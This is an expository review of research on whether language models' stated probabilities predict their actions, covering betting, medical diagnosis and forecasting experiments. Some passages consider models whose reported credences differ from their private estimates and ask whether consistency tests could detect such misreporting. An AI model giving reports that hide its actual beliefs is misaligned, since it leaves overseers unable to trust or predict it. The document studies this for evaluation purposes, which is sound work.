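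Pal and colleagues also tested two kinds of action that don't involve money. In one experiment, models answered trivia questions and were told to use a search tool only if unsure. The prompt said the tool gave reliably correct answers. Because models could interpret "unsure" differently, the researchers checked only whether each model searched less often as its separately measured confidence rose. They scored this with a rank correlation, from −1 to 1. Most scores were positive but well short of 1. Mistral's verbal reports and Llama's token probabilities had almost no relation to when those models searched.

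In the other experiment, the researchers challenged a model's answer to a question, for example by telling it that the answer was incorrect, and recorded whether it kept the answer. The questions covered the output of short programs, obscure facts, graduate-level science and grade-school mathematics. The researchers measured confidence by answer-token probability and, for the open models, also by agreement among 100 repeated answers. The table gives the rank correlation between confidence and the rate at which a model kept its answer, as well as the separate rates for right and wrong answers. Figures are averages over the four sets of questions.

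| Model | Correlation, token probability | Correlation, repeated answers | Kept right answers | Kept wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.58 | 50% | 33% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.76 | 0.57 | 51% | 33% |
| Mistral Small | 0.42 | 0.68 | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | not tested | 69% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | not tested | 77% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.56 | not tested | 67% | 52% |
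| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.44 | not tested | 61% | 27% |

GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which often bet against their measured credences, were the most predictable models here. Evidently, how a model performs on one kind of action is a poor predictor of how it performs on another. The results also depend on how confidence is measured. Llama's tendency to defend its answers appears unrelated to its confidence when measured by token probability, but moderately related when measured by repeated answers.

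When challenged, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 61% of its right answers and only 27% of its wrong ones, a much larger difference than GPT-4o's. Yet its token probabilities were worse than GPT-4o's at predicting which answers it would defend. Perhaps the challenge led it to work through the question again and find real mistakes, so its decision depended on information it didn't have when it first answered. A model can therefore revise its answers sensibly even when its earlier confidence predicts those revisions poorly.

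The correlation measures how consistently the rate of keeping answers rises with confidence, but not how steeply. If a model kept 50% of its least confident answers and 55% of its most confident ones, with a steady rise in between, the correlation would be 1. Yet the model's confidence would barely help predict whether it would keep any given answer.

Asking for a confidence level can also change what a model does. When Pal and colleagues had the three open models end each answer with a percentage, the average correlation based on repeated answers rose by 0.19. Telling the models to stick to confident beliefs and be flexible about doubtful ones raised it by 0.12. When the correlation was based on token probability instead, the gains were only 0.01 and 0.06, respectively.

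### Newer models betting on the World Cup

In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) collected bets from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok. Before each of the tournament's 104 matches, each model searched the web, gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and could stake up to $100 in virtual money. Each model gave its probabilities and its bet in a single reply, so any agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement across separate queries would be.

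The models gave nearly identical probabilities but staked different amounts. The correlation between a model's stake and its confidence was 0.85 for Grok, 0.54 for Gemini, 0.53 for GPT-5.5 and −0.20 for Claude. A good bet depends on the difference between credence and price, so these correlations don't show that Grok acted on its beliefs and Claude didn't. A bettor with $100 and logarithmic utility who gives a team an 80% chance at a price of 79 cents should stake about $5. The same bettor should stake about $14 on a team with a 40% chance at a price of 30 cents, even though that team probably won't win.

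Claude's negative correlation is compatible with this rule. According to Ding and colleagues, it staked more on unlikely results that it thought the market had underpriced. It lost 18% of what it staked over 73 bets, but this may be because its probabilities were wrong or it was unlucky, and doesn't show that its bets departed from its probabilities. Grok made a 10% profit, and Ding and colleagues describe its staking as Kelly-like, but the correlation between its stakes and the advantage it claimed over the market was only 0.13. A Kelly bettor does stake more on a favourite than on an outsider with the same advantage, but its stakes should also rise with the advantage.

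Gemini bet on 103 matches and Grok on all 104, which raises a further doubt about whether their bets agreed with their stated probabilities. The bookmakers' prices for the three possible results added up to about $1.05 per match, so a bettor who agreed exactly with the market's underlying probabilities would expect to lose about 5% of every stake. To justify betting so often, the models would have needed to find a result that was underpriced by more than this margin in practically every match. Yet each model's probabilities for a win by the first-listed team correlated at 0.97 or higher with the market's. Calculating the expected value of each bet at the model's own probabilities would be a better test of agreement than correlating stakes with confidence.

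### How often people act on their stated beliefs

People don't always act on their stated beliefs either. Yamin and colleagues note that researchers can't observe human beliefs directly, so they often judge methods of eliciting them by how well the results predict actions. In the usual experiment, subjects play a game for money and report how likely they think their opponent is to make each move. A subject best-responds by choosing the move with the highest expected payoff under the reported belief.

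In *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs* (2002), Yaw Nyarko and Andrew Schotter had subjects play a two-move game over many rounds. About 75% of the time, subjects best-responded, meaning they chose the move with the highest expected payoff given their stated beliefs about their opponent's move. Pedro Rey-Biel found a rate of about 67% for three-move games in *Equilibrium Play and Best Response to (Stated) Beliefs in Normal Form Games* (2009). In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games* (2008), Miguel Costa-Gomes and Georg Weizsäcker found that subjects failed to best-respond in almost half of 14 three-move games. Choosing at random would give a rate of 50% with two moves and 33% with three.

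The human rate of 75% is the closest comparison for the two-sided Metaculus bets, where the best of the 28 combinations of model, measure and utility function reached 79%. Most language models in that experiment seem to have done worse than people, and the GPT models much worse. But the human subjects reported their beliefs and made their choices in the same session about the same opponent, while the language models saw the market price only when they had to bet. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker also found signs that people paid more attention to the opponent's incentives when stating beliefs than when choosing a move. If language models also approach the two tasks differently, that could explain why their bets disagree with their earlier probabilities.

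Investors with real money at stake respond to their beliefs, but only weakly. In *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios* (2021), Stefano Giglio, Matteo Maggiori and colleagues matched Vanguard clients' survey answers to their actual holdings. An investor who expected stocks to return one percentage point more over the next year held about 0.7 percentage points more of their portfolio in stocks. In a standard portfolio model, the same difference in expected returns would lead an investor with a risk aversion of 4 who expects annual volatility of 20% to hold about 6 points more. Changes in belief were poor predictors of when investors would trade, but helped predict whether those who traded would buy or sell.

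## Testing reported beliefs when the model's preferences are unknown

A model that reports a 30% risk of disease and then diagnoses the disease may be acting consistently with its report if it has a strong preference for not missing sick patients. The diagnosis makes sense at 30% if missing a sick patient is more than about 2.3 times as bad as diagnosing a healthy one, and even at 1% if it is more than 99 times as bad. Unless we know the model's preferences, we can't use a single choice to rule out any reported credence between 0 and 1.

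Pal and colleagues tried to fix models' preferences by telling them what to maximise, but a model may not comply. Wilder argues in *do llms have beliefs* that sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences can rationalise any behaviour. He therefore thinks attributing beliefs is useful only relative to some standard of how a rational agent's beliefs and actions fit together. Yamin and colleagues, including Wilder, apply such a standard without assuming particular preferences. They take the reported credences to be the model's beliefs and ask whether any preferences could then account for its choices. Their paper has two versions, *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* and the revised *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, which analyse the choices somewhat differently.

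### A nearly rational agent

A perfect maximiser of expected utility would always make the same choice at the same credence, except in a tie. Language models generate their answers partly at random, so a test that strict would fail them for trivial reasons. The revised version instead assumes an agent that chooses how often to take each action. At credence p, it picks the frequencies λ that maximise

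Σ λₐvₐ(p) − C(λ),

where vₐ(p) is the expected utility of action a and C is a penalty that depends only on the frequencies. Without the penalty, the agent would always take the best action. With a penalty on extreme frequencies, it sometimes takes another one, especially when the two are almost equally good.

In softmax choice, the standard example, each action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its expected utility. Suppose missing a sick patient has a utility of −10, diagnosing a healthy one has a utility of −5, and correct decisions have a utility of 0. At a 30% credence that the patient is sick, the expected utility is −3.5 for diagnosing and −3 for clearing the patient. A softmax agent then diagnoses with probability 1/(1 + e^0.5), or about 38%. This probability rises to 50% at a credence of one third, the decision threshold, and to 98% at a credence of 60%. If all the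 utilities were ten times as large, the agent would diagnose less than 1% of patients at a credence of 30%, so the scale of the utilities also determines how noisy the choices are.

Yamin and colleagues assume only that the penalty is strictly convex, which gives the agent a single best set of frequencies at each credence, and that the patient's details affect the choice only through the credence. They don't assume softmax or any particular costs. Even these weak assumptions have two consequences that researchers can check.

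### Sufficiency

If the agent's choice depends on the patient only through its credence that the patient is ill, then among patients with the same credence, the choice can't be related to who is actually ill. Sufficiency applies this condition to the reported credence, so that once we know the report, the action tells us nothing more about whether the patient is ill.

Suppose a model reports a 30% risk of illness for each of 100 patients. It diagnoses 40, of whom 18 are ill, and clears 60, of whom 12 are ill. The report is perfectly calibrated, since 30 of the 100 are ill, but 45% of the diagnosed patients are ill, compared with only 20% of the cleared ones. A softmax agent that believed its report might also have diagnosed about 40 patients, but it would have picked them without regard to who was ill, so about 12 of them would have been ill.

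The model's actions therefore show that it had information missing from its report. For example, it might have had a credence of 45% that patients in one group were ill and 20% for the other group, diagnosed everyone above a threshold of one third, and reported 30% for both groups. The model never saw who was ill, so it must have got the extra information from the patients' descriptions.

Caution can't explain this pattern. A model that gave more weight to missed illness would diagnose more of the 100 patients, but the ones it diagnosed would be no likelier to be ill than the rest. Yamin and colleagues show that the pattern also can't be explained by the risk attitudes in prospect theory, a psychological account in which people overweight some probabilities and feel losses more than gains. Patients with the same credence would still have the same chance of a diagnosis, no matter how the model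 distorted that credence.

However, sufficiency can fail even when the model reports its beliefs honestly, if its preferences vary from patient to patient. Suppose 50 of the 100 patients are old and 50 are young, and the model believes and reports that each has a 30% risk of illness. In fact, 20 of the old patients and 10 of the young ones are ill. If the model diagnoses all the old patients and clears all the young ones because it thinks missing an illness is worse in old patients, 40% of the diagnosed patients will be ill and 20% of the cleared ones. Sufficiency fails here because the model has misjudged how risk varies with age and its preferences also depend on age.

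### Monotonicity

The second condition is that, if diagnosing is the better action when the patient is ill, the model should diagnose at least as often when it reports a higher credence of illness. A model that diagnosed 20% of patients at a reported risk of 20%, 70% at 50%, and 30% at 80% would fail. The difference in expected utility between diagnosing and clearing is a straight-line function of the credence, so no fixed set of utilities makes diagnosis more attractive as the risk rises to 50% and less attractive after that.

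With a third action, such as deferring the decision, the frequency of an action may rise and then fall as the credence rises. For example, a sensible doctor might clear low-risk patients, defer on uncertain ones and diagnose high-risk ones. The revised paper therefore gives each action a weight equal to its utility if the patient is ill minus its utility if the patient is well. Monotonicity then means that the average weight of the chosen actions never falls as the credence rises.

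Because the model's real preferences are unknown, Yamin and colleagues sort cases into groups by credence and search for any set of unequal weights on the model's choices that makes the average weight rise with credence. For example, let diagnosing have a weight of 1, deferring 0.5 and clearing 0. At a low credence, a model diagnoses 10% of patients, defers on 30% and clears 60%, for an average weight of 0.25. At a higher credence, the figures are 30%, 50% and 20%, and the average rises to 0.55. A model passes strictly if at least one set of weights makes the average rise wherever its choice frequencies change. It passes weakly if the best available set leaves the average flat across some of those changes, and fails if every set makes the average fall somewhere.

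### What the two conditions can establish together

Yamin and colleagues prove that these data can test nothing beyond sufficiency and monotonicity. If either condition fails, no agent of the assumed kind could have believed the reports and made those choices. If both hold, some such agent could have produced the observed pattern of reports, actions and outcomes. This second result requires allowing penalties that are not strictly convex.

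The proof of the second part constructs the agent by giving it the reported credences and having it take each action, at each credence, as often as the model did. Monotonicity guarantees that some utilities and some penalty make those frequencies optimal. Sufficiency guarantees that the agent's actions relate to the outcomes in the same way the model's did, because the model's actions are unrelated to the outcomes once the report is fixed. The agent therefore matches the model on these data, so no further test of the same data could show that the model's reports weren't its beliefs. Researchers would need other data, such as choices under different incentives or measurements of the model's internal activity.

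Even if a model passes the tests, researchers can't infer its preferences without assuming more about the noise in its choices. Softmax is one assumption that suffices, because it makes the log-odds of choosing an action a straight-line function of the reported risk. Suppose an agent diagnoses 38% of patients at a reported risk of 30% and 98% at 60%. Its log-odds of diagnosing are about −0.5 and 4, and the line through those points crosses zero at a risk of one third, so the agent must treat missing a sick patient as twice as bad as a false alarm. With an unrestricted penalty, the line needn't be straight, and the penalty itself could make one action more likely whatever the patient's condition. The same choices would then fit many different ratios of how bad the two errors are.

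This inference also depends on the reports being accurate. A softmax agent with the same preferences that halved every credence before reporting it would start diagnosing more often than not at a reported risk of one sixth, because its real credence would then be one third. Researchers who believed its reports could fit its choices perfectly, but they would infer that it considered a missed case five times as bad as a false alarm instead of twice as bad.

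### Four medical tasks

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 (with high and minimal reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnoses. They took structural heart disease cases from hospital records and diabetes or prediabetes cases from a US health survey. For fever and infant colic, they used probability models built by a pediatrician. They tested each model on 200 cases per diagnosis, with five repetitions.

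Each case briefly described a patient, such as a man aged 50 to 69 in hospital with a particular abnormality on his electrocardiogram. In one context, the model gave a probability that the patient had a given condition. In a separate context, it said whether it could make a decision and what it would decide if it had to. The researchers treated its answers in the second context as a choice among diagnosing the condition, ruling it out and deferring. The decision prompt didn't say how bad each outcome would be, so the model's preferences were unknown.

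They then estimated how strongly actions and outcomes were related among cases with similar reports. In all 16 pairings of model and task, the estimate was positive and its 95% confidence interval excluded zero. By this test, none of the four models gave fully sufficient reports on any task.

Recalibrating the reports to match the observed rates of disease, without reversing their order, didn't help. The estimated relationship stayed above zero in every pairing and grew in most. Recalibration can't restore information that a report lacks, and it can remove information by giving the same value to patients whose original reports differed. The action can then add more information to what the report provides.

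The first version of the paper measured the size of the violations by comparing two predictors of the model's action. One used only the model's report, and the other used both the report and the true outcome. If sufficiency holds, adding the outcome shouldn't improve the prediction. The table gives the percentage by which adding it reduced log loss, a penalty for assigning low probability to the action the model took. The averages weight the four tasks equally.

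| Model | Average gain | Smallest gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 5.2% | 0.2% (diabetes) | 11.5% (colic) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6.1% | 0.6% (colic) | 12.3% (diabetes) |
| DeepSeek R1 | 6.5% | −2.4% (diabetes) | 22.8% (fever) |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 11.7% | 2.8% (diabetes) | 16.4% (heart disease) |

In the example of the 100 patients, knowing who was ill would reduce the log loss by about 5%. On average, GPT-5 with high reasoning left about as much out of its reports as a model that reports a 30% chance of illness for every patient, but diagnoses a group in which 45% are ill and clears a group in which 20% are. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5's average gain was more than twice as large. The gain also varied widely between tasks. DeepSeek's reports omitted a good deal about fever, but on diabetes, adding the outcome made the predictor slightly worse.

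These gains make the rejection in all 16 pairings look less decisive. For Llama on colic, the estimated relationship between action and outcome was the strongest of all, at 0.42. With three possible actions, a relationship that strong should let an ideal predictor reduce its log loss by at least a quarter, yet the measured gain was 0.6%. Either the predictor missed nearly all of the relationship or the estimate was far too high. Repeated patients may have inflated the estimate. It compares each case with its three nearest neighbours, and some of these may be the same patient, because each patient appears five times with the same outcome. The revised version reverses the comparison by adding the action to a prediction of the outcome, and finds a gain clearly above zero in only 8 of the 16 pairings.

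Yamin and colleagues also gave both predictors the full description of the patient, to allow for preferences that depend on features such as age. The gains mostly shrank but remained statistically significant in 12 of 16 pairings. In the first version, they took this to mean that context doesn't fully explain the inconsistency. But a model that hasn't seen the outcome can't act on anything about the patient beyond the description. If a predictor has already extracted everything relevant from that description, adding the outcome can't improve its predictions. The remaining gains are therefore more likely to reflect the predictor's limitations than anything the models knew.

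The models did much better on monotonicity. In the revised analysis, 9 of the 16 pairings passed strictly, 6 passed weakly and one failed. The first version compared actions two at a time and found no significant violation between diagnosing and clearing except for Llama on diabetes, where half the comparisons went the wrong way. Half the pairings had some violation involving deferral, though GPT-5 with high reasoning had none on any task. Pairwise tests also assume that the option to defer doesn't change the relative odds of the other two actions, so some of those violations may be weak evidence about the reports.

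So a higher reported risk nearly always went with choices suited to a higher risk, even though the reports often omitted something the models acted on. Wilder describes strong models as "pretty close (though not 100%)" to meeting such conditions. That seems fair for GPT-5 with high reasoning, but less so for DeepSeek on fever. All these models date from 2025, and the cases were short lists of clinical facts, so the results may not hold for newer models working from full medical records.

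### Coherence is a separate matter

Neither test requires a model's credences to obey the axioms of probability. In the first version, Yamin and colleagues tested one consequence of those axioms separately. Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk of heart disease at 30%. In answer to further questions, it estimates the risk at 50% if her blood pressure is high and 20% if it isn't, and rates the two possibilities as equally likely. Those answers imply an overall risk of 35%, which is inconsistent with the original 30%.

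On most tasks, the language models' discrepancies were substantially larger than those of a simple statistical model trained on the true probabilities. No language model was consistently the most coherent, and those that did better on the decision tests weren't necessarily more coherent.

An agent can act on its credences even when they are incoherent, meaning that they break the rules of probability. Suppose it has a credence of 60% that a team will win and 50% that it won't. It pays 58 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the team wins and 48 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't. It has spent $1.06 to receive $1, so it will lose 6 cents whatever happens, which philosophers call a Dutch book. Yet an observer who knew both credences would have predicted both purchases, since each ticket was priced below what the agent expected it to return. *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* argues that any next-word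 predictor must give incoherent probabilities and so be open to such losses. Even if that's right, the probabilities could still guide what the model does.

Coherence matters more for deciding whether the credences are beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein note that the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis treat coherence as a precondition for attributing any beliefs at all. Coherence also matters to an observer who combines several reports to forecast one action, because if they are incoherent, the forecast will depend on which reports the observer uses.

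The first version also tested whether the reports stayed the same when the task changed. A rational agent's belief about a patient shouldn't depend on what is at stake. The researchers told models that their probabilities would be scored by squared error or by absolute error, then compared the answers with those to the standard prompt. For three of the four model settings, the differences were about as large as the variation between repeated answers to the same prompt. Llama's answers moved by about 22 percentage points under either rule.

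However, the absolute-error version is a strange test of honesty because it rewards misreporting. At a credence of 30%, reporting 30% has an expected absolute error of 0.42, while reporting 0% has an expected error of only 0.30. A model that tried to minimise the stated error would have answered 0 or 1 instead of its credence. The models that kept their answers steady were apparently giving a probability and ignoring the scoring rule. That makes their reports more trustworthy, but suggests that announcing a scoring rule does little to motivate a model.

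### Noisy reports and deliberate ones

Noise alone can make honest reports fail the sufficiency test, even if they are right on average. Suppose a model has an accurate credence of 20% for half its patients and 40% for the other half, and diagnoses the disease whenever its credence is above one third. Its reports are too high or too low by 10 percentage points, with equal probability. Patients with a reported risk of 30% are then an even mixture of the two groups. The model diagnoses those it places at 40% and clears those it places at 20%, so its decisions help predict which of these patients have the disease, though their reported risk is the same.

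Noise of this size is realistic. When Yamin and colleagues repeated the standard prompt, the reports for a given patient had an average standard deviation of about 0.10, and 0.09 for GPT-5 with high reasoning. In the example, knowing the outcomes would improve predictions of the model's actions by about 3.5%, compared with the 5.2% average for GPT-5 with high reasoning. The example shows that noise could produce a violation of similar size, but not how much of GPT-5's gain came from noise, because real cases are more varied than two groups of patients.

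Averaging repeated reports would help separate the two explanations, because it should shrink a violation caused by noise but not one caused by a consistent omission. The mean of five independent reports has less than half the standard deviation of a single report. Smolin and Wilder treat each report as a noisy measurement of a hidden belief, which they infer from many answers. When they tested sufficiency using the inferred belief, the average violation for highly capable models was below 5% on their scale. The example of the 100 patients would score 20% on the same scale. However, they inferred the belief partly from the decisions under test, so it already included some of the information those decisions revealed.

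Passing the tests is also only weak evidence that a model's reports are sincere. The agent that halves its credences passes both tests. Comparing its reports with the true rates of disease would show that they were too low, but would not distinguish it from a model that honestly underestimated the risk. Another model might privately put a patient's risk at 80%, report 30%, and then choose just as it would at 30%, so its actions would not reveal the higher estimate. The tests can catch a model that understates the risk for some patients but still acts on its more accurate private estimates, because among patients with the same reported risk, its choices will then correlate with who is sick.

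A model can pass even if its reports are unrelated to its choices. Yamin and colleagues describe an agent that reports a random number and acts at random. Its actions carry no information about the outcome, so sufficiency holds. Its choice frequencies are the same at every reported credence, so weak monotonicity also holds. Yet its reports would predict its actions no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.5.

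## Predicting unseen decisions from one inferred degree of belief

A model can pass Yamin and colleagues' tests even if its reports predict nothing, but Smolin and Wilder test prediction directly. They treat a model's credence about a case as a hidden number that each of its answers noisily reflects. They estimate this number from some of the answers and use the estimate to predict the others.

Suppose researchers tell a model to screen a patient for kidney disease if the risk is at least a given cut-off. The model screens when the cut-off is 10% or 20%, but not when it is 33%, so its credence that the patient has the disease is probably between 20% and 33%. The researchers could then predict that it will accept a 4:1 bet that the patient has the disease, which is favourable above 20%, and decline a 2:1 bet, which is favourable only above 33%. If it instead declined the 4:1 bet and accepted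 the 2:1 bet, no single credence would fit all its answers.

### One hidden number behind many answers

Let z be the hidden credence. For each yes-or-no decision, Smolin and Wilder assume that

logit Pr(yes) = α + β × logit(z),

where logit(z) is log(z/(1 − z)), the logarithm of the odds. They estimate the constants α and β separately for each prompt, and β must be positive. The credence at which the model says yes half the time is its decision threshold for that prompt, and β determines how sharply its choices change around the threshold. With a threshold of 20% and a β of 3, the model says yes 83% of the time at a credence of 30% and 8% of the time at a credence of 10%. With a β of 0.5, the figures are 57% and 40%, so knowing the credence would barely help.

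The researchers assume that when a prompt asks for a probability, the model's reports scatter around z, which puts z on the same scale as the reports. They also assume that a model's answers about a case are related only through z, so once z is accounted for, the variation in one answer is unrelated to the variation in the others.

Without restrictions like these, a single number could predict any set of decisions. Researchers could give each patient a number whose decimal digits listed the model's decisions, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The number 0.1101 would mean that the model said yes to the first, second and fourth prompts and no to the third. It would reproduce every decision but have nothing to do with kidney disease. Wilder points out that a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs. A prediction counts as evidence of belief only if the number relates to the decisions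 in a way that makes sense as acting on a belief.

Smolin and Wilder also tried looser versions of their model, one with more flexible curves and one with two hidden numbers per case. Neither predicted the answers detectably better, so one number per case seems to be enough. That number needn't be a degree of belief, though, since an alarming word in a patient's file could also push all the answers in the same direction.

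### Patients, werewolves and survey experiments

The researchers used 500 cases in each of three domains. The kidney cases are patient profiles from a US health survey, with facts such as age, diabetes and smoking. The Werewolf cases are transcripts of games, played by other language models, in which players with hidden roles try to vote out the werewolves among them. The tested model sees what one of the innocent players could see and judges whether a specific other player is a werewolf. In the forecasting cases, the model reads about two versions of a survey experiment and judges which will produce the higher average answer. In one experiment, people read a news story about either mobile networks or a rising stock market, then said how well blue-collar workers had done over the past year.

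For each case, the model answered 16 separate prompts. Three asked how likely something was, as a number, a range of probabilities or a verbal label. One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 presented the decision in three framings, each at four thresholds. At a threshold of 20%, the kidney prompts were:

- Screen the patient if the probability of kidney disease is at least 20%.
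- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a sick patient costs four times as much as screening a healthy one.
- Accept or decline a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.

Anyone maximising expected value would give the same answer to all three. The other thresholds were 5%, 10% and 33%. Because these are all low, the results are weak evidence about actions that a model should take only when it is nearly certain.

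The nine models were Gemma 3 in three sizes (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. For each model and domain, the researchers fitted the constants on about 80% of the cases and tested the predictions on the rest (roughly 100 cases). They dropped any case in which a model failed to give all 16 answers in the required format. Llama lost 37% of its Werewolf cases this way, while the GPT-5.6 models lost almost none.

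### Predictions for new cases, framings and domains

Smolin and Wilder inferred z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also tested the reverse, using the decisions to predict the likelihood answers. For the most capable models, the concordance index was between 0.8 and 0.95, where 0.5 is chance, and the predictions accounted for about 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much worse for weaker models, and generally improved with a model's score on an independent index of capability.

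These results are far better than one might expect given how often the older models bet against their measured credences, but the two experiments were scored differently. The earlier one counted bets on the wrong side, so a model did worse if it set its threshold wrongly, whereas the concordance index does not depend on where the threshold is set.

The prompts may also have made the decisions easier to predict. All 16 included an instruction to reason before answering, and one framing gave the cut-off as a probability. A model can respond to that framing by estimating the probability again and comparing it with the cut-off. Its earlier report will predict the decision if the two estimates are similar. This is still prediction from one prompt to another, but it may not hold for decisions in which nothing prompts the model to estimate a probability.

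A harder test was whether the predictions worked for a framing that the researchers hadn't used to fit the constants. For this they replaced the separate constants for each prompt with a shared pair:

logit Pr(yes) = α + β × [logit(z) − logit(τ)],

where τ is the threshold implied by the instructions. They fitted α and β on two framings and predicted decisions in the third. They did the same with domains, fitting on two and predicting the third, and then combined the two tests. For the most capable models, the AUROC was close to 1, and the predictions accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. For weaker models, accuracy was well below what it had been when the researchers could fit each prompt separately.

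The matched framings make the near-perfect AUROC less impressive. In that version of the test, Smolin and Wilder inferred z from the model's other decisions about the same case, including decisions at the same threshold. To predict whether a model would accept the 4:1 bet, an observer could copy its decision when a missed case was treated as four times as bad as a needless test. Copying would usually work for a model that follows instructions consistently, without any notion of belief. But the results were similar when they inferred z from the likelihood answers alone, which leaves no decisions to copy. The main exception was that the predictions accounted for less of the variation when Werewolf was the new domain.

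### How much a single verbal report recovers

Asking a model 15 or 16 questions to predict one decision is rarely practical, so Smolin and Wilder compared predictions based on all the other answers with predictions based only on the numerical probability the model reported. For the best models, predictions from the reported probability alone achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of those using all the other answers.

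This percentage is a share of the improvement over chance, which is a concordance index of 0.5. If all the other answers gave an index of 0.92 and the single report gave 0.88, the report would recover 0.38/0.42, or about 90%, of the improvement. A weak model might score 0.65 with all the other answers and 0.58 with the report, for a share of about 53%. Its report would be a poor summary of its inferred degree of belief, which would also predict its behaviour poorly. Smolin and Wilder found this combination in weak models.

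The 15 answers in this comparison included the other two likelihood questions, which a numerical report should predict especially well, so the share for decisions alone could be somewhat different. Still, for a strong model in these domains, an observer can learn most of what they need to know about which cases it will act on by asking it for one probability.

### Thresholds that move with the wording

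Knowing which cases a model considers riskier doesn't reveal the threshold at which its decision changes. Smolin and Wilder estimated the threshold each model used in each framing and plotted the results for Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.6 Terra. GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds were closest to those in its instructions. The weaker models' thresholds were further from the instructed ones and differed between framings that should have been equivalent. Models often required a higher credence to accept a bet than to take the same action in another framing.

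Suppose a model screens a patient when its credence is above 20%, if the prompt states that cut-off, but accepts the equivalent 4:1 bet only when its credence is above 35%. At a credence of 30%, it screens the patient and refuses the bet. An observer can explain both choices with that one credence only if they know the threshold for each framing. Predictions for weak models could therefore work well on familiar prompts but fail on a new framing.

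A bias in the reports couldn't make a model seem to use one threshold for screening and another for betting. The researchers measure thresholds on the scale of the reports, so a model that halved every credence before reporting it would seem to use thresholds that were too low in every framing. Caution about betting could explain the difference, and Smolin and Wilder take no position on whether such caution is irrational.

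The three framings differ mainly in how they express the stakes, and other changes of wording can have much larger effects. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), 82 models faced two logically equivalent versions of a voting problem that set individual interests against those of a group. They chose the same option in 4.3% of trials when the wording stressed individual risk and in 68.8% when it stressed cooperation. A threshold fitted to one version would have predicted choices in the other very poorly.

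Reasoning before answering may also reduce framing effects. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) tested models that answer without reasoning first, using choices worded as either lives saved or lives lost. In two of the six, choice rates differed by 28 to 66 percentage points between the wordings. It also cites evidence that reasoning models are largely insensitive to the wording. Smolin and Wilder always asked for reasoning first, so their strongest model's steady thresholds might not hold when it has to answer immediately.

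### One model, many running instances

The predictions so far come from separate conversations, so they concern the credence a model tends to form whenever it sees a case. But a model's reasoning varies between conversations, and it may reach a different credence in each one. Smolin and Wilder studied this by branching the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases per domain, they had each model write five passages about how likely the outcome was, without asking it for a number. They then continued each passage five times and asked for a probability in each continuation.

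As noted earlier, about half the variation in a model's probabilities for a given case depended on which passage it had written. This fraction doesn't show how large the variation was. Suppose a model's credences vary between patients with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and its reports for any one patient have a standard deviation of 7 points. The passages then account for only about 5% of the total variation, and a credence measured in one conversation will predict the credence in the next one well. If the reports for one patient also had a standard deviation of 20 points, the passages would account for 25%, and the choice of which instance to ask would matter much more.

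In a second experiment, the researchers generated 20 passages per case and had the model answer all 16 prompts after each one. They then predicted the answers that followed one passage, using other answers that followed either the same passage or a different one about the same case. Answers from a different passage usually had some predictive power, which suggests that instances of a model have similar beliefs. Answers from the same passage generally predicted better, sometimes by a large margin.

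The model-level credence is therefore something like an average around which the instances vary. It is the better predictor of how often a model will screen a certain type of patient over many runs. To predict what a running agent will do next, it is better to copy its conversation so far and ask the copy for a probability. This doesn't disturb the original agent, although its belief may still change if it reasons further before acting.

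A shared passage has an advantage because it is part of the prompt for both the report and the decision. If the passage includes the conclusion that a patient's age and diabetes make disease likely, both answers can follow from that sentence. The experiment didn't cover personas. Wilder asks whether a model whose personas act very differently is better described as a platform that simulates several agents or as one agent whose beliefs underlie all the personas. Branching under different personas would show whether their credences agree, but would not establish which description is better.

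### Would another model's credence predict as well?

All 16 prompts about a patient contain the same patient profile. Any competent model will tend to report a high risk for a 70-year-old with diabetes and decide to screen. The inferred degree of belief could therefore reflect how risky the patient looks to almost anyone, and little that is particular to the model. One could check this by predicting one model's decisions from another model's credences.

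Smolin and Wilder don't report, in the paper or its appendices, how much accuracy is lost when one model's reported probabilities are used to predict another model's decisions. Their data would allow this test, because all nine models answered the same cases. For example, they could use GLM-5's reported probabilities to predict GPT-5.6 Terra's decisions. Transfer to new framings and domains doesn't replace this test, because any estimate of z can be put into the formula with the shared constants. GLM-5's probability, or the output of a medical risk calculator, might transfer just as well.

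Another model's credences might often predict a model's decisions nearly as well as its own. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, whereas the errors of human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes. The credences of the strongest models, whose decisions Smolin and Wilder predicted best, may therefore be the easiest to replace with another model's.

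Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, ran a similar control on a different kind of report: models' predictions of their own behaviour, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. The study covered nine behavioural evaluations and 12 model configurations, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. Even when a model saw the exact test questions, its predictions had an average correlation of only 0.24 with its behaviour. The average of other models' predictions about themselves correlated more strongly with that model's behaviour, at 0.35.

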